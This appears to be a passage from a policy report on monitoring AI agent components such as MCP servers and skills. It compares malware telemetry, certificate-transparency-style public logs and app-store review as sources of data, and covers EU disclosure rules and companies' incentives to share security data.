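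This process gives VirusTotal nearly complete coverage of what people publish on ClawHub, which it rarely has for ordinary software. VirusTotal cannot learn from it who installed a skill or whether an agent used it. Two experimental plugins, which appear on the same blog page as VirusTotal's *Crowdsourced AI += Knostic* (2026), come closer to telemetry. The first, VT-sentinel, monitors the folders an OpenClaw agent uses and checks new files as they appear. By default it sends only the hashes of instruction files, so that users don't upload private prompts.

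The other plugin works with an agent called Hermes. It hashes the files the agent writes, looks up the hashes on VirusTotal and adds the verdicts to the text the model reads, so the agent can take them into account before its next step. By default, it lets the agent continue if VirusTotal is unavailable. Both plugins are community projects, not official products, and VirusTotal reports no figures for how many people use them. If the plugins became popular, their lookups could provide a count of file sightings much like an antivirus company's, including files that agents create for themselves and never publish.

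### Questions that telemetry can answer

Endpoint data is most useful once someone has identified a harmful component. A regulator deciding whether to issue a warning needs to know how many people are exposed, and a lab needs to know whether a blocked server is still running on its users' machines. Counts of downloads or listings are weak evidence of either.

| Question | What endpoint data can provide | Main gap |
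|---|---|---|
| How many machines have a harmful version? | A count within hours or days | Machines without the product |
| When did it first appear? | The earliest sighting, if the company kept records of files it had not flagged | Changes to remote servers, which leave no new file |
| Do people remove it after a warning? | A daily count of remaining installations | Machines that stop reporting |
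| Is a new component malicious? | Its rarity and the programs it downloads | Many harmless components are rare |
| Are agents spreading to new industries? | Installations by industry | Small firms, home users and actual use |
| How much money do agents move? | Very little | Payment records |

An observatory could answer the first three questions with a daily total for each hash and the number of machines that reported that day, both supplied by a security company. It wouldn't need a copy of everything on a customer's machine. Without the number of reporting machines, a server could seem to disappear when customers had only switched to another security product.

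For a remote server, Defender can record the address and count the devices that have it in their configuration, which gives a reasonable estimate of how many users a compromised server could affect. But the program behind an address can change, so the earliest sighting shows when people began to use the server but not when it became dangerous.

Endpoint data is less reliable for describing the whole ecosystem. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. The survey is better evidence of adoption than download counts because its data comes from the machines, but it covers only developers.

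## Requiring public registration: certificate transparency

An antivirus company can count a component only on its own customers' machines. Public logs cover website certificates much more fully, because the main browsers refuse any certificate whose issuer hasn't entered it in them. If hosts likewise refused MCP servers and skills that weren't in public logs, an observatory would have a nearly complete list of public components that nobody could alter without being detected.

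### Web certificates and the DigiNotar attack

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the server presents a certificate, a file that ties a domain name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority (CA) signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Every browser or operating system accepts certificates from any CA on its list of trusted CAs.

Any trusted certificate authority (CA) can issue a certificate for any domain, including one whose owner has never dealt with that CA. In 2011 someone hacked the Dutch CA DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. An attacker who has such a certificate and can intercept a victim's connection can pose as the real site without triggering a warning. At the time, the site's owner had no reliable way to find out that the certificate existed. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple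 TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes the hack as leading to certificate transparency, a system of public logs that Google proposed.

### How logging works

A new certificate usually goes through five steps:

1. The CA prepares a draft, called a precertificate, and submits it to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed time.
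3. The CA puts these promises into the final certificate and gives it to the website.
4. The browser checks the promises when it connects. Many browsers require them from at least two logs.
5. Monitors download new entries and search them for particular domains. An owner who finds a certificate they never requested can alert the CA and the browser makers.

The draft is needed because the final certificate has to contain the logs' promises, and a log can't issue a promise for a certificate it hasn't received.

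Logs accept certificates without checking whether the domain's owner approved them. Li, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, point out that a fraudulent certificate still works in a browser once it has been logged. Logging therefore exposes fraud only if someone examines the logs.

Few CAs logged their certificates until browsers forced them to. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google announced in 2016 that Chrome would require logging from October 2017. Most CAs still logged little, and Google moved the deadline to April 2018. Logging then rose steeply among the five CAs that issued 99% of certificates. One of them, the non-profit Let's Encrypt, began logging in March 2018 at more than two million entries a day. A voluntary log of agent components would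 probably stay as sparse as the early certificate logs.

The organisations that run the logs have a stake in web security. They include Google, several CAs and the network company Cloudflare. The Certificate Transparency project's timeline records that Let's Encrypt opened a free log in 2019. In 2026 the operators still appear to pay for the logs themselves. Relying on a few operators carries a risk. Scheitle and colleagues found that Let's Encrypt sent most of its entries to a handful of logs, and that the load caused performance problems at one of Cloudflare's.

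### Checking a log without downloading it

A log is of little use if its operator can delete an embarrassing entry. Certificate logs prevent this with a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all entries into a single hash called the root.

In a log with eight entries, for example, the operator hashes each entry to get h1 to h8, then hashes these in pairs to get h12, h34, h56 and h78. Hashing those in pairs gives h1234 and h5678, and hashing these two together gives the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and publishes both.

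An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. For entry 3, the operator supplies three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The person checking computes h3 from the entry and then, writing H for the hash function, calculates:

- h34 = H(h3, h4)
- h1234 = H(h12, h34)
- root = H(h1234, h5678)

If the result matches the signed root, entry 3 is in the log. Nobody knows a practical way to invent hashes that would produce a match for a missing entry.

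Each extra hash doubles the number of entries a proof can cover, so a proof for a log with n entries needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. For a log of the 65,175 skills that ClawHub listed in June, a proof would need at most 16 hashes (log₂ 65,175 ≈ 15.99), or 512 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose a monitor saved the root, H(h1234, h56), when the log had six entries. Once the log has eight, the operator supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The monitor hashes the first two together and should get the old root. It then computes H(h1234, H(h56, h78)) and should get the new one. If the operator had altered entry 3 in the meantime, h1234 would be different and no set of hashes would pass both checks.

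An operator could still show different people different versions of a log, each of which would pass its own consistency checks. Monitors can catch this by comparing the roots they have received, because two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove misconduct.

### How the logs helped to end trust in Symantec

Symantec was once one of the largest CAs. In 2015, after Google flagged an unauthorised certificate for google.com, Symantec reported that it had issued 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found several more in a few minutes, using only the logs. Symantec searched again and found 164 more, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016, almost two years before the rule applied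 to other CAs.

On 19 January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, published a list of about 270 suspicious certificates he had found by searching the logs for words such as "test" and "example". *Issue T*, Symantec's account of the incident, confirms that 127 of them came from Symantec's system. CrossCert, a Korean partner, had issued all 127. CrossCert's latest audit could not have caught them, because they were dated either years before the audit period or just after it.

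The logs provided the lead, but most of the evidence against Symantec came from other sources. When Google proposed in March 2017 that Chrome gradually stop trusting Symantec's certificates, it said that its questions to Symantec had expanded the problem from 127 certificates to at least 30,000. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* says that CrossCert had issued over 10,000 certificates and Symantec's other partners over 20,000, so Google's figure seems to count everything these partners issued rather than known errors. Symantec objected that it had no evidence of faulty certificates from the other partners. The logs couldn't settle the dispute because they don't record whether a CA checked an applicant properly, so Mozilla relied on audits and Symantec's answers for that.

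Even with strong evidence, the browsers had to act slowly. In early 2015, Symantec had issued more than 30% of valid certificates, so rejecting them all at once would have broken a large part of the web. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) scheduled the rejection in two stages, in April and October 2018, and Firefox followed a similar timetable. The last stage came 21 months after Ayer's post. Meanwhile, Symantec arranged to sell its certificate business to another CA, DigiCert.

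Ayer could expose the certificates but not block them. *SoK* (2023), a survey of public logs, observes that only browser makers can block a CA. The makers of agent hosts would have the same power over component publishers.

### Certificates that nobody noticed

The 1.1.1.1 case shows how long a harmful entry can go unreported in a public log. Cloudflare runs 1.1.1.1, a service that devices use to look up the addresses of websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian CA called Fina issued 12 certificates for it without permission. Fina entered them in the public logs, yet the first public report came on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate. On 3 September, Zhang (2025) noted in *Incident Report* that three were still valid, including one from May.

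Cloudflare runs a log and sells a service that alerts customers to unauthorised certificates, but it failed to protect itself. Its system didn't send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses such as 1.1.1.1. Its filters were also too weak for the number of certificates it handles, and it hadn't switched on alerts for all its domains because it got too many irrelevant ones. Staff misjudged two direct reports before they noticed a third on a public mailing list. Microsoft blocked the certificates about ten and a half hours later.

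Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, and Fina said it had issued them for internal testing. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's products didn't trust Fina. Cloudflare still called the discovery lucky. Most of the software that makes encrypted connections to 1.1.1.1 doesn't require certificates to be logged, so an attacker could have used an unlogged one against any of those programs that trusted Fina.

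Monitors can also miss entries. Li and colleagues searched five of them for certificates belonging to 1,000 of the most visited websites and compared each monitor's results with the combined results of all five. The share of missing certificates ranged from 12.6% to 52.3%. Some monitors had backlogs, some had never recovered data from an outage, and one seemed to mishandle precertificates. The gaps were smaller for less popular websites, where the best monitor missed 1% or less.

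At least one of these figures, the 47.1% that the study reports for SSLMate, is doubtful. When Kimura (2023), in *Reliability of Monitors*, asked a mailing list whether anyone had fixed the problem, Ayer, who founded SSLMate, replied that the study had misjudged it. He said that the researchers had read only the first page of multi-page results and had been unable to name one valid certificate that SSLMate lacked. Ayer has a commercial interest, but his complaint is specific enough to take seriously.

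A smaller experiment by Li and colleagues is more convincing because they knew which certificates the monitors should return. They obtained 102 certificates for their own domains and waited for the monitors to find them. Four monitors, including SSLMate, returned all 102 within eight hours. Facebook's monitor was still missing 21 after about four weeks. An observatory could use the same method to test any service that searches a component log, by registering harmless components and recording which ones the service reports.

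### What attackers learn from public logs

Anyone can read a certificate log, including people looking for targets. Scheitle and colleagues created 11 random web addresses and revealed them only by obtaining certificates for them. Strangers' computers began looking up the addresses between 73 seconds and about three minutes after the certificates appeared in the logs. Nine of the addresses received a web connection within about two hours, and one machine probed 30 ports, the numbered entry points through which a computer accepts connections.

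An address in the logs that begins with "dev" or "webmail" suggests what is running there, and Symantec once operated a special log that hid this part of each address. By combining common prefixes from the logs with a list of known domains, Scheitle and colleagues found 18.8 million working addresses that were not in their data, 17.7 million of which were also missing from a large public database. Defenders can also use the logs, which contained more than 126,000 addresses that seemed to imitate Apple, PayPal and three other services to steal passwords.

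Logging agent components would create similar problems. An entry for a company's payroll server could tell attackers that an agent has access to salaries and where to find the server. Publishing only a hash of the entry would hide these details, but then nobody could search the log for servers that misuse a company's name. The simplest solution is to log only the components that their publishers offer to the public.

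### A public log for agent components

A component log would need more detail than the official MCP Registry records, because agents respond to text as well as code.

| Logged item | What people could notice | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's verified account | A stranger publishing under a company's name | An honest publisher whose account someone has stolen |
| Version and date | A release the real publisher didn't make | A harmful change in a routine release |
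| File hash | A registry delivering different files to different users | Malicious code in the file that everyone receives |
| Tool descriptions or skill text | New instructions to the model | Instructions that the agent fetches later from a website |
| Declared permissions | A release that asks for more access | False or missing declarations |
| Remote address | A move to another host | A new program at the same address |

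The registry is best placed to submit entries for packages and skills, since it receives the files and could make logging part of publication. Operators of remote servers could submit their own entries after proving they control the domain. The log would return a signed promise to add the entry, which the registry would deliver alongside the package because putting it inside would change the file's hash.

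Before loading a component, the host would compute its hash, check that it matches the promise and refuse the component if it doesn't. Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and OpenClaw could all enforce this rule. Chrome could set a deadline that CAs took seriously because so many people used it, but a host with few users would have little influence over publishers, so several hosts might need to agree on a date. They could begin with warnings, then refuse unlogged tools that send email or move money, and later refuse all unlogged components.

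Hosts would have to make an exception for private components, and attackers would try to exploit it. An attacker could use a malicious web page to tell users to install a server by hand and mark it as private. Employers could control the list of exceptions on work computers, but home users would have only the host's warning to protect them.

Reading the whole log would be far easier than it is for certificates. Li and colleagues estimated that in 2018 a monitor had to download at least 28 GB a day, too much for most website owners. If listings were the same size as the average certificate entry, about 6 KB, all 65,175 on ClawHub would take up about 390 MB, and ten versions of each would fit in 4 GB. Entries with long skill texts would be larger, but a small company could probably check the entire log itself.

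In the postmark-mcp case, a log could have alerted Postmark when the impostor published the first version, 15 releases before the theft began. Postmark would only have had to search the log for its own name, though it could already have done the same on npm, which was public. The log would have added a reliable alert in one place and a record that the attacker couldn't delete. It would not have identified the backdoor, because version 1.0.16 would have had a valid entry like the versions before it.

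### Why a log can't show how a remote server behaves

For a local package, the logged hash covers the program that will run on the user's machine. For a remote server, the log can record the server's address and the tool descriptions the server sent on a given day, but neither the log nor the host has a copy of the program to hash.

A host could hash the tool descriptions each time it connects and compare the result with the log. This would reveal new instructions to the model, or a server that sends different descriptions to different users. It wouldn't reveal a change to the server's code that left the descriptions the same, such as the line that made postmark-mcp copy users' emails.

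Certificates have the same limitation. A log can show that a bank has a certificate, but not what the bank's website does with a customer's password. An observatory would have to study remote servers by testing them repeatedly, obtaining records from the services they act on, or investigating incidents. Even then, a server could behave well during a test and badly for a chosen victim.

### Existing package logs and proposals for agents

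Programmers already use public logs for software packages. Google runs a checksum database for its programming language, Go. When a developer first downloads a version of a public Go package, the Go software compares the file's hash with the one in the database and stops if they differ. The database uses a Merkle tree, so Google can't secretly change an old hash. Package authors don't submit anything, because the database adds a version the first time someone requests it. Developers can exempt private packages.

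Hosts could copy this design for agent components and get wide coverage without waiting for publishers to cooperate. It would guarantee that everyone who installs a given version gets the same file, which would make it hard to send a malicious copy to one victim. It wouldn't help if the published version itself were malicious.

Sigstore, an open-source project, uses a public log to connect software to the person or system that signed it. A publisher signs in with an existing account, receives a certificate that lasts a few minutes and uses it to sign the package. The log records the signature. npm uses Sigstore for an optional feature that links a package to its source code and to the automated process that built it. The impostor behind postmark-mcp could have used this feature without lying, since the link would have led to the impostor's own code. npm also installs packages without such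 a link, so it doesn't compel participation the way Chrome does.

Two recent proposals would log agents instead of their components. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) describes AGTP-LOG, which would record when a platform creates, suspends, reinstates, retires or revokes an agent. The proposal is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many internet standards. It is not a standard, and the task force has not endorsed it. The May version was due to expire on 27 November.

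Hood argues that agents couldn't forge their own records, because the platform signs them. But the platform also runs the log and is the only party allowed to add entries, so it could leave out an agent it wanted to hide from outsiders. The draft postpones detailed rules for outside witnesses and monitors. It also says that Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires cryptographically verifiable records, but the article requires only automatic logging.

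The draft also has a circular step. The log accepts a new agent's record only if the record contains the agent's ID, which is a hash of the agent's founding document. But the platform is supposed to calculate the ID after adding the log's receipt to that document. Certificate transparency avoids this problem by logging a precertificate first.

The other proposal, the 1F916 Protocol Project's *The Agent Record* (2026), gives each agent its own log and relies more on outsiders. Independent witnesses check a consistency proof, sign the new root and publish their signatures where the registry can't alter them. The project says its registry serves more than 600 agents and publishes a new root every five minutes. Like AGTP-LOG, it is a draft rather than a standard, and it has no format for tools or skills.

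The project's early problems are a warning for anyone building a component log. Two outside reviewers found that its checking software could accept a forged record if the forger also supplied the key for verifying it. The project then discovered that an arithmetic error made the software accept false inclusion and consistency proofs for any log with a claimed size above about 4.3 billion entries. The project fixed these faults, but as of August no outside developer had built a working verifier from the draft alone.

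## Obtaining data from gatekeepers: app-store review

Public logs do not screen out malicious components. App stores review software before listing it, and in doing so collect data that public logs lack, such as the developer's identity, the reasons for a rejection and the number of installations. The companies that run the stores keep most of this data private, so an observatory seeking similar data from agent directories needs to know which parts are worth requesting.

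### How app review works

Stores differ in the details, but most follow the steps below.

| Step | What happens | Data the store gains | What outsiders usually get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer identity | The developer proves who they are | Legal name, contact details, links to other accounts | A display name |
| Automated checks | Software looks for malware and excessive permissions | Scan results for each file | Nothing about individual apps |
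| Human review | A reviewer tries the app and decides | Notes, test results, reason for rejection | Yearly totals |
| Publication | The app appears in the store | Installations by version, date and country | The listing, sometimes a rough install count |
| Update review | The store checks the new version | Differences between versions, a second decision | Version number and date |
| User reports | Users complain about an app | Text and date of each complaint | Public ratings and reviews |
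| Removal | The store withdraws the app or closes the account | Reason, date, number of users affected | A missing listing, yearly totals |
| Appeal | The developer contests the decision | The developer's evidence, the outcome | Yearly totals |

An observatory would learn most by combining data on when a harmful version of an app appeared, when the first complaint arrived, when the store removed the app, and how many people had it by then. It could then work out how many people were exposed and for how long. Neither Apple's nor Google's yearly figures include this information.

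### What Apple and Google report

Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* counts 9,100,620 submissions, of which Apple rejected 2,093,244 (23%). More than 1.2 million of the rejections were new apps and nearly 800,000 were updates, according to MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026). Apple also removed 166,899 apps from a store of about 2.2 million.

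The 23% doesn't measure the share of harmful apps, because developers can submit the same app several times and most rejections have little to do with danger. Apple cited its performance rules, which cover faults such as crashes, in 1,354,418 rejections and its safety rules in only 151,159. The reasons for removals are also mixed. Apple removed 90,608 apps for fraud and another 72,271 in a clean-up of outdated apps. It also reports 2,045 removals that governments demanded, 1,213 of them in Russia. Those apps stayed available in other countries.

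Developers appealed 26,305 app removals, and Apple restored 423 apps. Apple says it restored so few because most of the appealed apps were illegal or fraudulent. That may be right, but Apple would report similar numbers if it rarely admitted its mistakes.

Google publishes less data, omitting the number of submissions and the number of apps it removed after publication. In 2025 it kept more than 1.75 million apps that broke its policies off Google Play and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* gives higher totals for 2024 (2.36 million apps and 158,000 accounts) and suggests that fewer malicious apps are reaching review. Some of the decline could instead come from weaker detection, or from honest developers fixing mistakes earlier with the automated checks Google lets them run before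 submitting.

None of these totals measures how much harm app review missed. Google's published total of 1.75 million blocked apps would be the same if it caught 95% of the apps that break its rules and missed about 92,000, or if it caught 80% and missed about 440,000.

A store could estimate how many harmful apps it missed by letting outsiders examine a random sample of approved apps. If they checked 3,000 apps from Apple's store and found three harmful ones, the estimate for the whole store would be about 2,200, with a 95% interval of roughly 450 to 6,300. Google has released a detection rate before. *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues at Google, 2015) reported that Google's system detected 96.5% of malicious Chrome extensions, and that Google removed half of the malware within 25 minutes of its creation.

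### Harmful extensions in the Chrome Web Store

Browser extensions are small programs that add features to a browser and, like agent components, often work with a user's private data. Google reviews them before they appear in the Chrome Web Store. It doesn't archive the ones it removes, but a service called ChromeStats has copied the store's listings daily since July 2020. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) used those copies to study 10,426 extensions that Google removed for malware and 15,404 that it removed for breaking store policies. The paper also followed 184 vulnerable extensions from an earlier study.

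The malicious extensions had been in the store for an average of 380 days since their last update. The average for vulnerable extensions was 1,248 days, and half were still available and vulnerable two years after researchers disclosed the flaws. The malicious extensions had 280 million users in total, counting each person once for every such extension they had. Most had few users, but a quarter had more than 5,000.

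Hsu and colleagues call these durations minimums, because earlier versions may have been harmful too. But for malware, the average could be too high. ChromeStats checks the store once a day, so it would miss most extensions that Google removed within minutes. An extension that loads code from a website can also turn malicious long after its last update. TeleApp, for example, was last updated in December 2013, and Google found malware in it in June 2022, but the dates don't show how long it had been dangerous.

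The study's biggest limitation is that its malware sample contains only extensions that Google eventually caught, so the study measures how late Google caught them but not how many malicious extensions it never found. According to Techzine's *‘Substantial risk of malicious extensions in Chrome Web Store’*, Google responded that less than 1% of extensions contain malware. That could still mean a great deal of harm, since one percent of the 124,094 extensions in the store in February 2023 would be about 1,240, and a few popular ones could reach millions of people.

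Some of the delay looks avoidable. Nine screenshot extensions shared an identical script, yet Google removed three on different dates between January and March 2023 and left the others. Google had also removed 1,041 of one developer's extensions for malware, while 434 of that developer's extensions remained in the store. An observatory with file hashes and publisher IDs could have pointed out both patterns. User ratings would not have helped, since malicious and harmless extensions both had a median rating of about five stars out of five.

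The problem continued after 2023. *It's not Easy* (Rosenzweig, Dalla Valle and colleagues, 2025) reports that some malicious extensions still get past Google's vetting. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) collects 341 known malicious extensions and finds that attackers are exploiting the popularity of generative AI to spread such extensions.

The ShadyPanda campaign shows how attackers can pass review with harmless extensions and make them malicious later. Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* describes five extensions that behaved normally from 2018 until a mid-2024 update let them download and run new code every hour. One of them, Clean Master, had more than 200,000 installations and both "Featured" and "Verified" status, according to Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda's Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025).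 A reviewer could have examined the update, but not the code that the extensions fetched later.

### Review at the main agent directories

In January, Liu and colleagues listed mandatory review among the protections that Chrome Web Store extensions had and agent skills lacked. Agent directories now have rules for what they list, but how much they check varies widely.

OpenAI began accepting submissions of third-party apps for ChatGPT in December 2025. It now calls them plugins and lists them in a directory that ChatGPT and Codex share. Under OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, developers must verify their identity or business. OpenAI then copies the tools' names, descriptions, input formats and labels from the server, and may run automated scans or review the plugin by hand. After publication, it fetches the tools again from time to time. It removes deleted tools at once and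 holds back new ones until they pass automated checks. If a tool's description changes, users keep the old description until the new one passes.

This would catch a server that later adds malicious instructions to a tool's description. Like a public log, it would miss a remote version of postmark-mcp, because OpenAI keeps no copy of the server's code and changes to that code take effect immediately. That version might still have failed the first review, since OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbid impersonation and unofficial connectors to other companies' services.

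Anthropic calls the MCP servers in its directory "connectors". It scans each submission automatically and, by default, lists it as a "Community" connector. It may then select connectors that seem especially useful, have people test every tool in a slower review, and label them "Verified". Anthropic warns that this is not a security audit and that a developer can change the tools afterwards. A reviewer who sent a test email through postmark-mcp would probably have seen it arrive and approved the tool.

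Reviewers do check the labels that developers attach to their tools. Claude can run a tool labeled read-only without asking the user, but it always asks before running one labeled destructive. Anthropic therefore rejects any single tool that can both read and change data. Its plugins for Claude Code go through automated screening, and those that pass a stricter human review earn a badge, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic launches official Claude Code plugin directory on GitHub* (2026).

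The official MCP Registry checks who controls a name but not what the software does. Its *Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation", although the maintainers remove malware, illegal content and spam when they can. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, people report a malicious server by opening an issue on GitHub. An observatory can therefore read these complaints, which other directories do not publish.

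ClawHub publishes the most about individual components. Each skill has an audit status (such as Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious), a separate risk level for how much power it has, and a list of findings with the text that prompted them. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists three parts of the audit: NVIDIA's SkillSpector, a scanner from Tencent and ClawHub's own risk analysis. In May OpenClaw also listed VirusTotal, so anyone comparing audit results across 2026 would have to allow for that change. ClawHub leaves out findings in which it has low confidence, so the published list is not a full record of what the scanners flagged.

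| Directory | Identity | Before listing | After listing | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI plugins | Verified person or business | Tool definitions, test cases, privacy policy, skill scans | Repeated checks of tool definitions, user reports | Listings |
| Anthropic connectors | Verified contact details, no proof of domain ownership | Automated scan, plus a test of every tool for Verified status | Ongoing reviews, with no stated schedule | Listings and review labels |
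| Official MCP Registry | Proof of control over a GitHub account or domain | Format and ownership of the name | Manual removal | Full records and abuse reports |
| ClawHub | An account, with staff review of disputed names | Instructions, files and declared permissions | User reports, daily checks on publishers | Listings, audit findings and install counts |

None of these policies commits a directory to publishing yearly totals like Apple's. The directories also exclude some of the components that regulators care about most. OpenAI doesn't allow plugins that transfer money, and Anthropic normally refuses connectors that do. A financial regulator who obtained all the data from these two directories might find few, if any, of the 1,578 payment servers that Stein counted.

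### Advantages and drawbacks of gatekeepers

A gatekeeper can connect a component to a real person or company. If OpenAI finds that one plugin steals data, it can look for others from the same verified business, whereas a crawler may have only a username. The gatekeeper can also act on what it finds. A lab that controls the host can stop its own agents from calling a remote server, whereas deleting postmark-mcp from npm left installed copies running.

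Gatekeepers may also know how much people use a component. Anthropic ranks connectors by usage and shows developers how much their own servers are used. According to its security documentation, it also logs the inputs and responses of tool calls. These records are much closer to actual use than npm's download counts. ClawHub's install counts are weaker evidence of use. OpenClaw's *Telemetry* explains that they include only people who have logged in and left telemetry on.

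The main argument against relying on gatekeepers is that they have other interests. In its guidelines, OpenAI asks for plugins that do things its products can't already do, and it bans the sale of digital subscriptions. Both rules may improve the directory, but they could also keep out competitors. An observatory shouldn't count a rejection as evidence of harm unless it knows the reason. A company may also be slow to publish figures that make its own directory look unsafe.

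The rules can also be uneven. Anthropic promises a single review process with no preferred connectors, yet only Verified connectors can show embedded websites in Claude, and developers can't apply for that status. OpenAI accepts server addresses that vary by customer only from developers it has an established relationship with. Attackers can exploit uneven checks. Hsu and colleagues found that malicious extensions tended to list many separate Google addresses instead of requesting access to every website, perhaps because the broader request leads to a closer review.

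Much of the burden of review falls on small developers. They may need to supply a demo account with sample data, a privacy policy and a set of test cases, then wait for a decision that OpenAI won't give a timeline for or expedite. Some will publish elsewhere. Anyone with a remote server's address can add it to Claude as a custom connector, which Anthropic doesn't review, so stricter rules could mean that the gatekeeper's data misses new components.

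### What EU law requires platforms to disclose

Some data on app stores exists because the law requires it. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*, required by the EU's rules on fairness to business users, counts 48 complaints between July 2024 and July 2025 and gives an average handling time of 3.96 days.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, goes much further. Under Article 17, a company that hosts users' content must send the affected user a statement of reasons when it removes or restricts content for being illegal or breaking its rules. Article 24 requires online platforms to submit these statements, without personal data, to a public, searchable database run by the European Commission. Each statement includes the type of restriction, the facts, the rule involved and whether the company used automated tools.

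A list of dated decisions would be more useful to an observatory than yearly totals, but a statement doesn't have to include a component's hash, version or number of users. Article 17 also exempts deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, and it is less clear how it applies to software that a store rejects before publication. Harmful components that nobody noticed won't appear in the database.

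Article 40 lets vetted researchers request internal data from very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and a formal designation from the Commission. Apple's App Store and Google Play both qualify. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to the regulator in the country where the platform is established, which is Ireland for both stores. They must be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and show that they need it to study systemic risks in the EU. The platform can object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or weaken security. A researcher could ask, for example, how long fraudulent apps had been available and how many Europeans had installed them.

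The Act probably covers some agent directories. It defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, which seems to describe a catalogue of developers' listings. The definition excludes minor, ancillary parts of a service, and OpenAI or Anthropic could argue that its directory is only such a part of its chatbot. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets don't have to use the database, and that exemption might cover the operators of ClawHub and the official registry. Researchers would get access only if the Commission designated the directory or a larger service that includes it. It is also uncertain whether everyone who uses ChatGPT would count as a user of its plugin directory.

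### The three models compared

The table compares malware telemetry, certificate transparency and app-store review as ways to collect data about agent components.

| | Malware telemetry | Certificate transparency | App-store review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Machines with one company's product, including private components on them | Nearly all public components, if the main hosts require logging | Everything submitted to one directory, including rejected components |
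| Compulsion | Weak: customers choose the product and often whether to share data | Strong if hosts refuse unlogged components, otherwise weak | Strong for developers who want a listing, weak for outsiders who want the data |
| Speed | Hours or days after a component reaches a machine | Minutes or hours after publication, but someone has to read the log | Before publication for the company, often a year later for the public |
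| Evidence of use | Good for installations, limited for calls | None | Good where the company also runs the host, but mostly private |
| Privacy cost | High: records show what is on people's machines | Low for users, though entries can expose a publisher's systems | Low for totals, high for call logs and developers' identity documents |
| Ease of evasion | Moderate: attackers can alter files or move the harmful code to a remote server | Hard to avoid the log, easy to log a malicious component | Moderate: attackers can behave well until approval, or use custom connectors |

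## Getting companies to share data

An observatory can copy a public registry without asking anyone, but it needs a company's agreement or a legal mandate to get private data such as Microsoft's count of installed MCP servers or Anthropic's logs of tool calls. Companies have good reasons to refuse, and most sharing schemes address only some of those reasons.

### Why companies withhold data

Sharing costs money, since staff have to extract the records, convert them to a common format and remove customers' details. A lab that reports a malicious server on 4,000 of its users' machines also creates evidence that those users could use to sue it, and may get bad publicity for a problem that its competitors keep quiet about. Data on which connectors people use could help rivals decide what to build. Competitors that exchange data may also worry about antitrust law.

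The organisation that collects the data might leak it too. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) gives the example of NGSS, a security company that cut ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre. NGSS claimed that CERT had passed details of software flaws to third parties, including potential competitors. In the paper's model, a company's losses from leaks rise as it shares more but fall as its competitor shares more. If only one lab admits to malicious connectors, it looks careless, so an observatory could reduce the damage by publishing every company's figures on the same day.

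Free riding is a problem even if no shared data leaks. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two companies that can each benefit from part of the other's security spending. Suppose two host makers each spend £1 million a year on vetting components, and 30% of each one's work is useful to the other. If they share, each can cut its spending to about £770,000 and be as well protected as before, because 770,000 + 0.3 × 770,000 is about £1 million. But each would do better still by taking the other's findings and withholding its own. Gordon and colleagues conclude that without incentives to share, companies will break the agreement and spend too little on security.

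They also find that sharing can raise or lower overall security, depending on how easily one company's work can replace another's. If labs relied on a shared blocklist and cut their own vetting, together they might find fewer malicious components.

Gal-Or and Ghose are more optimistic. In their model, when one company shares or invests more, the other does too, and the gains from sharing are larger for big companies and in competitive industries. The results differ partly because Gordon and colleagues study costs, while Gal-Or and Ghose study how sharing affects customers' demand. Some of the companies' gain also comes from weaker price competition, which hurts customers. Both papers are theoretical and cover only two companies, so they are more useful for identifying incentives than for predicting what AI labs will do.

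### A ten-company example

Suppose ten companies can each send data to an observatory. Sharing costs a company 5, and its data are worth 2 to each of the ten companies. The company that shares also gets this benefit because the observatory sends its analysis back. The table shows how one company's gain depends on how many others share.

| Others that share | Gain if it shares | Gain if it withholds and everyone has access | Gain if it withholds and only contributors have access |
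|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 15 | 18 | 0 |

If everyone has access to the shared data, a company always gains 3 more by withholding its own data than by sharing it. All ten therefore withhold and gain nothing, although each would gain 15 if they all shared.

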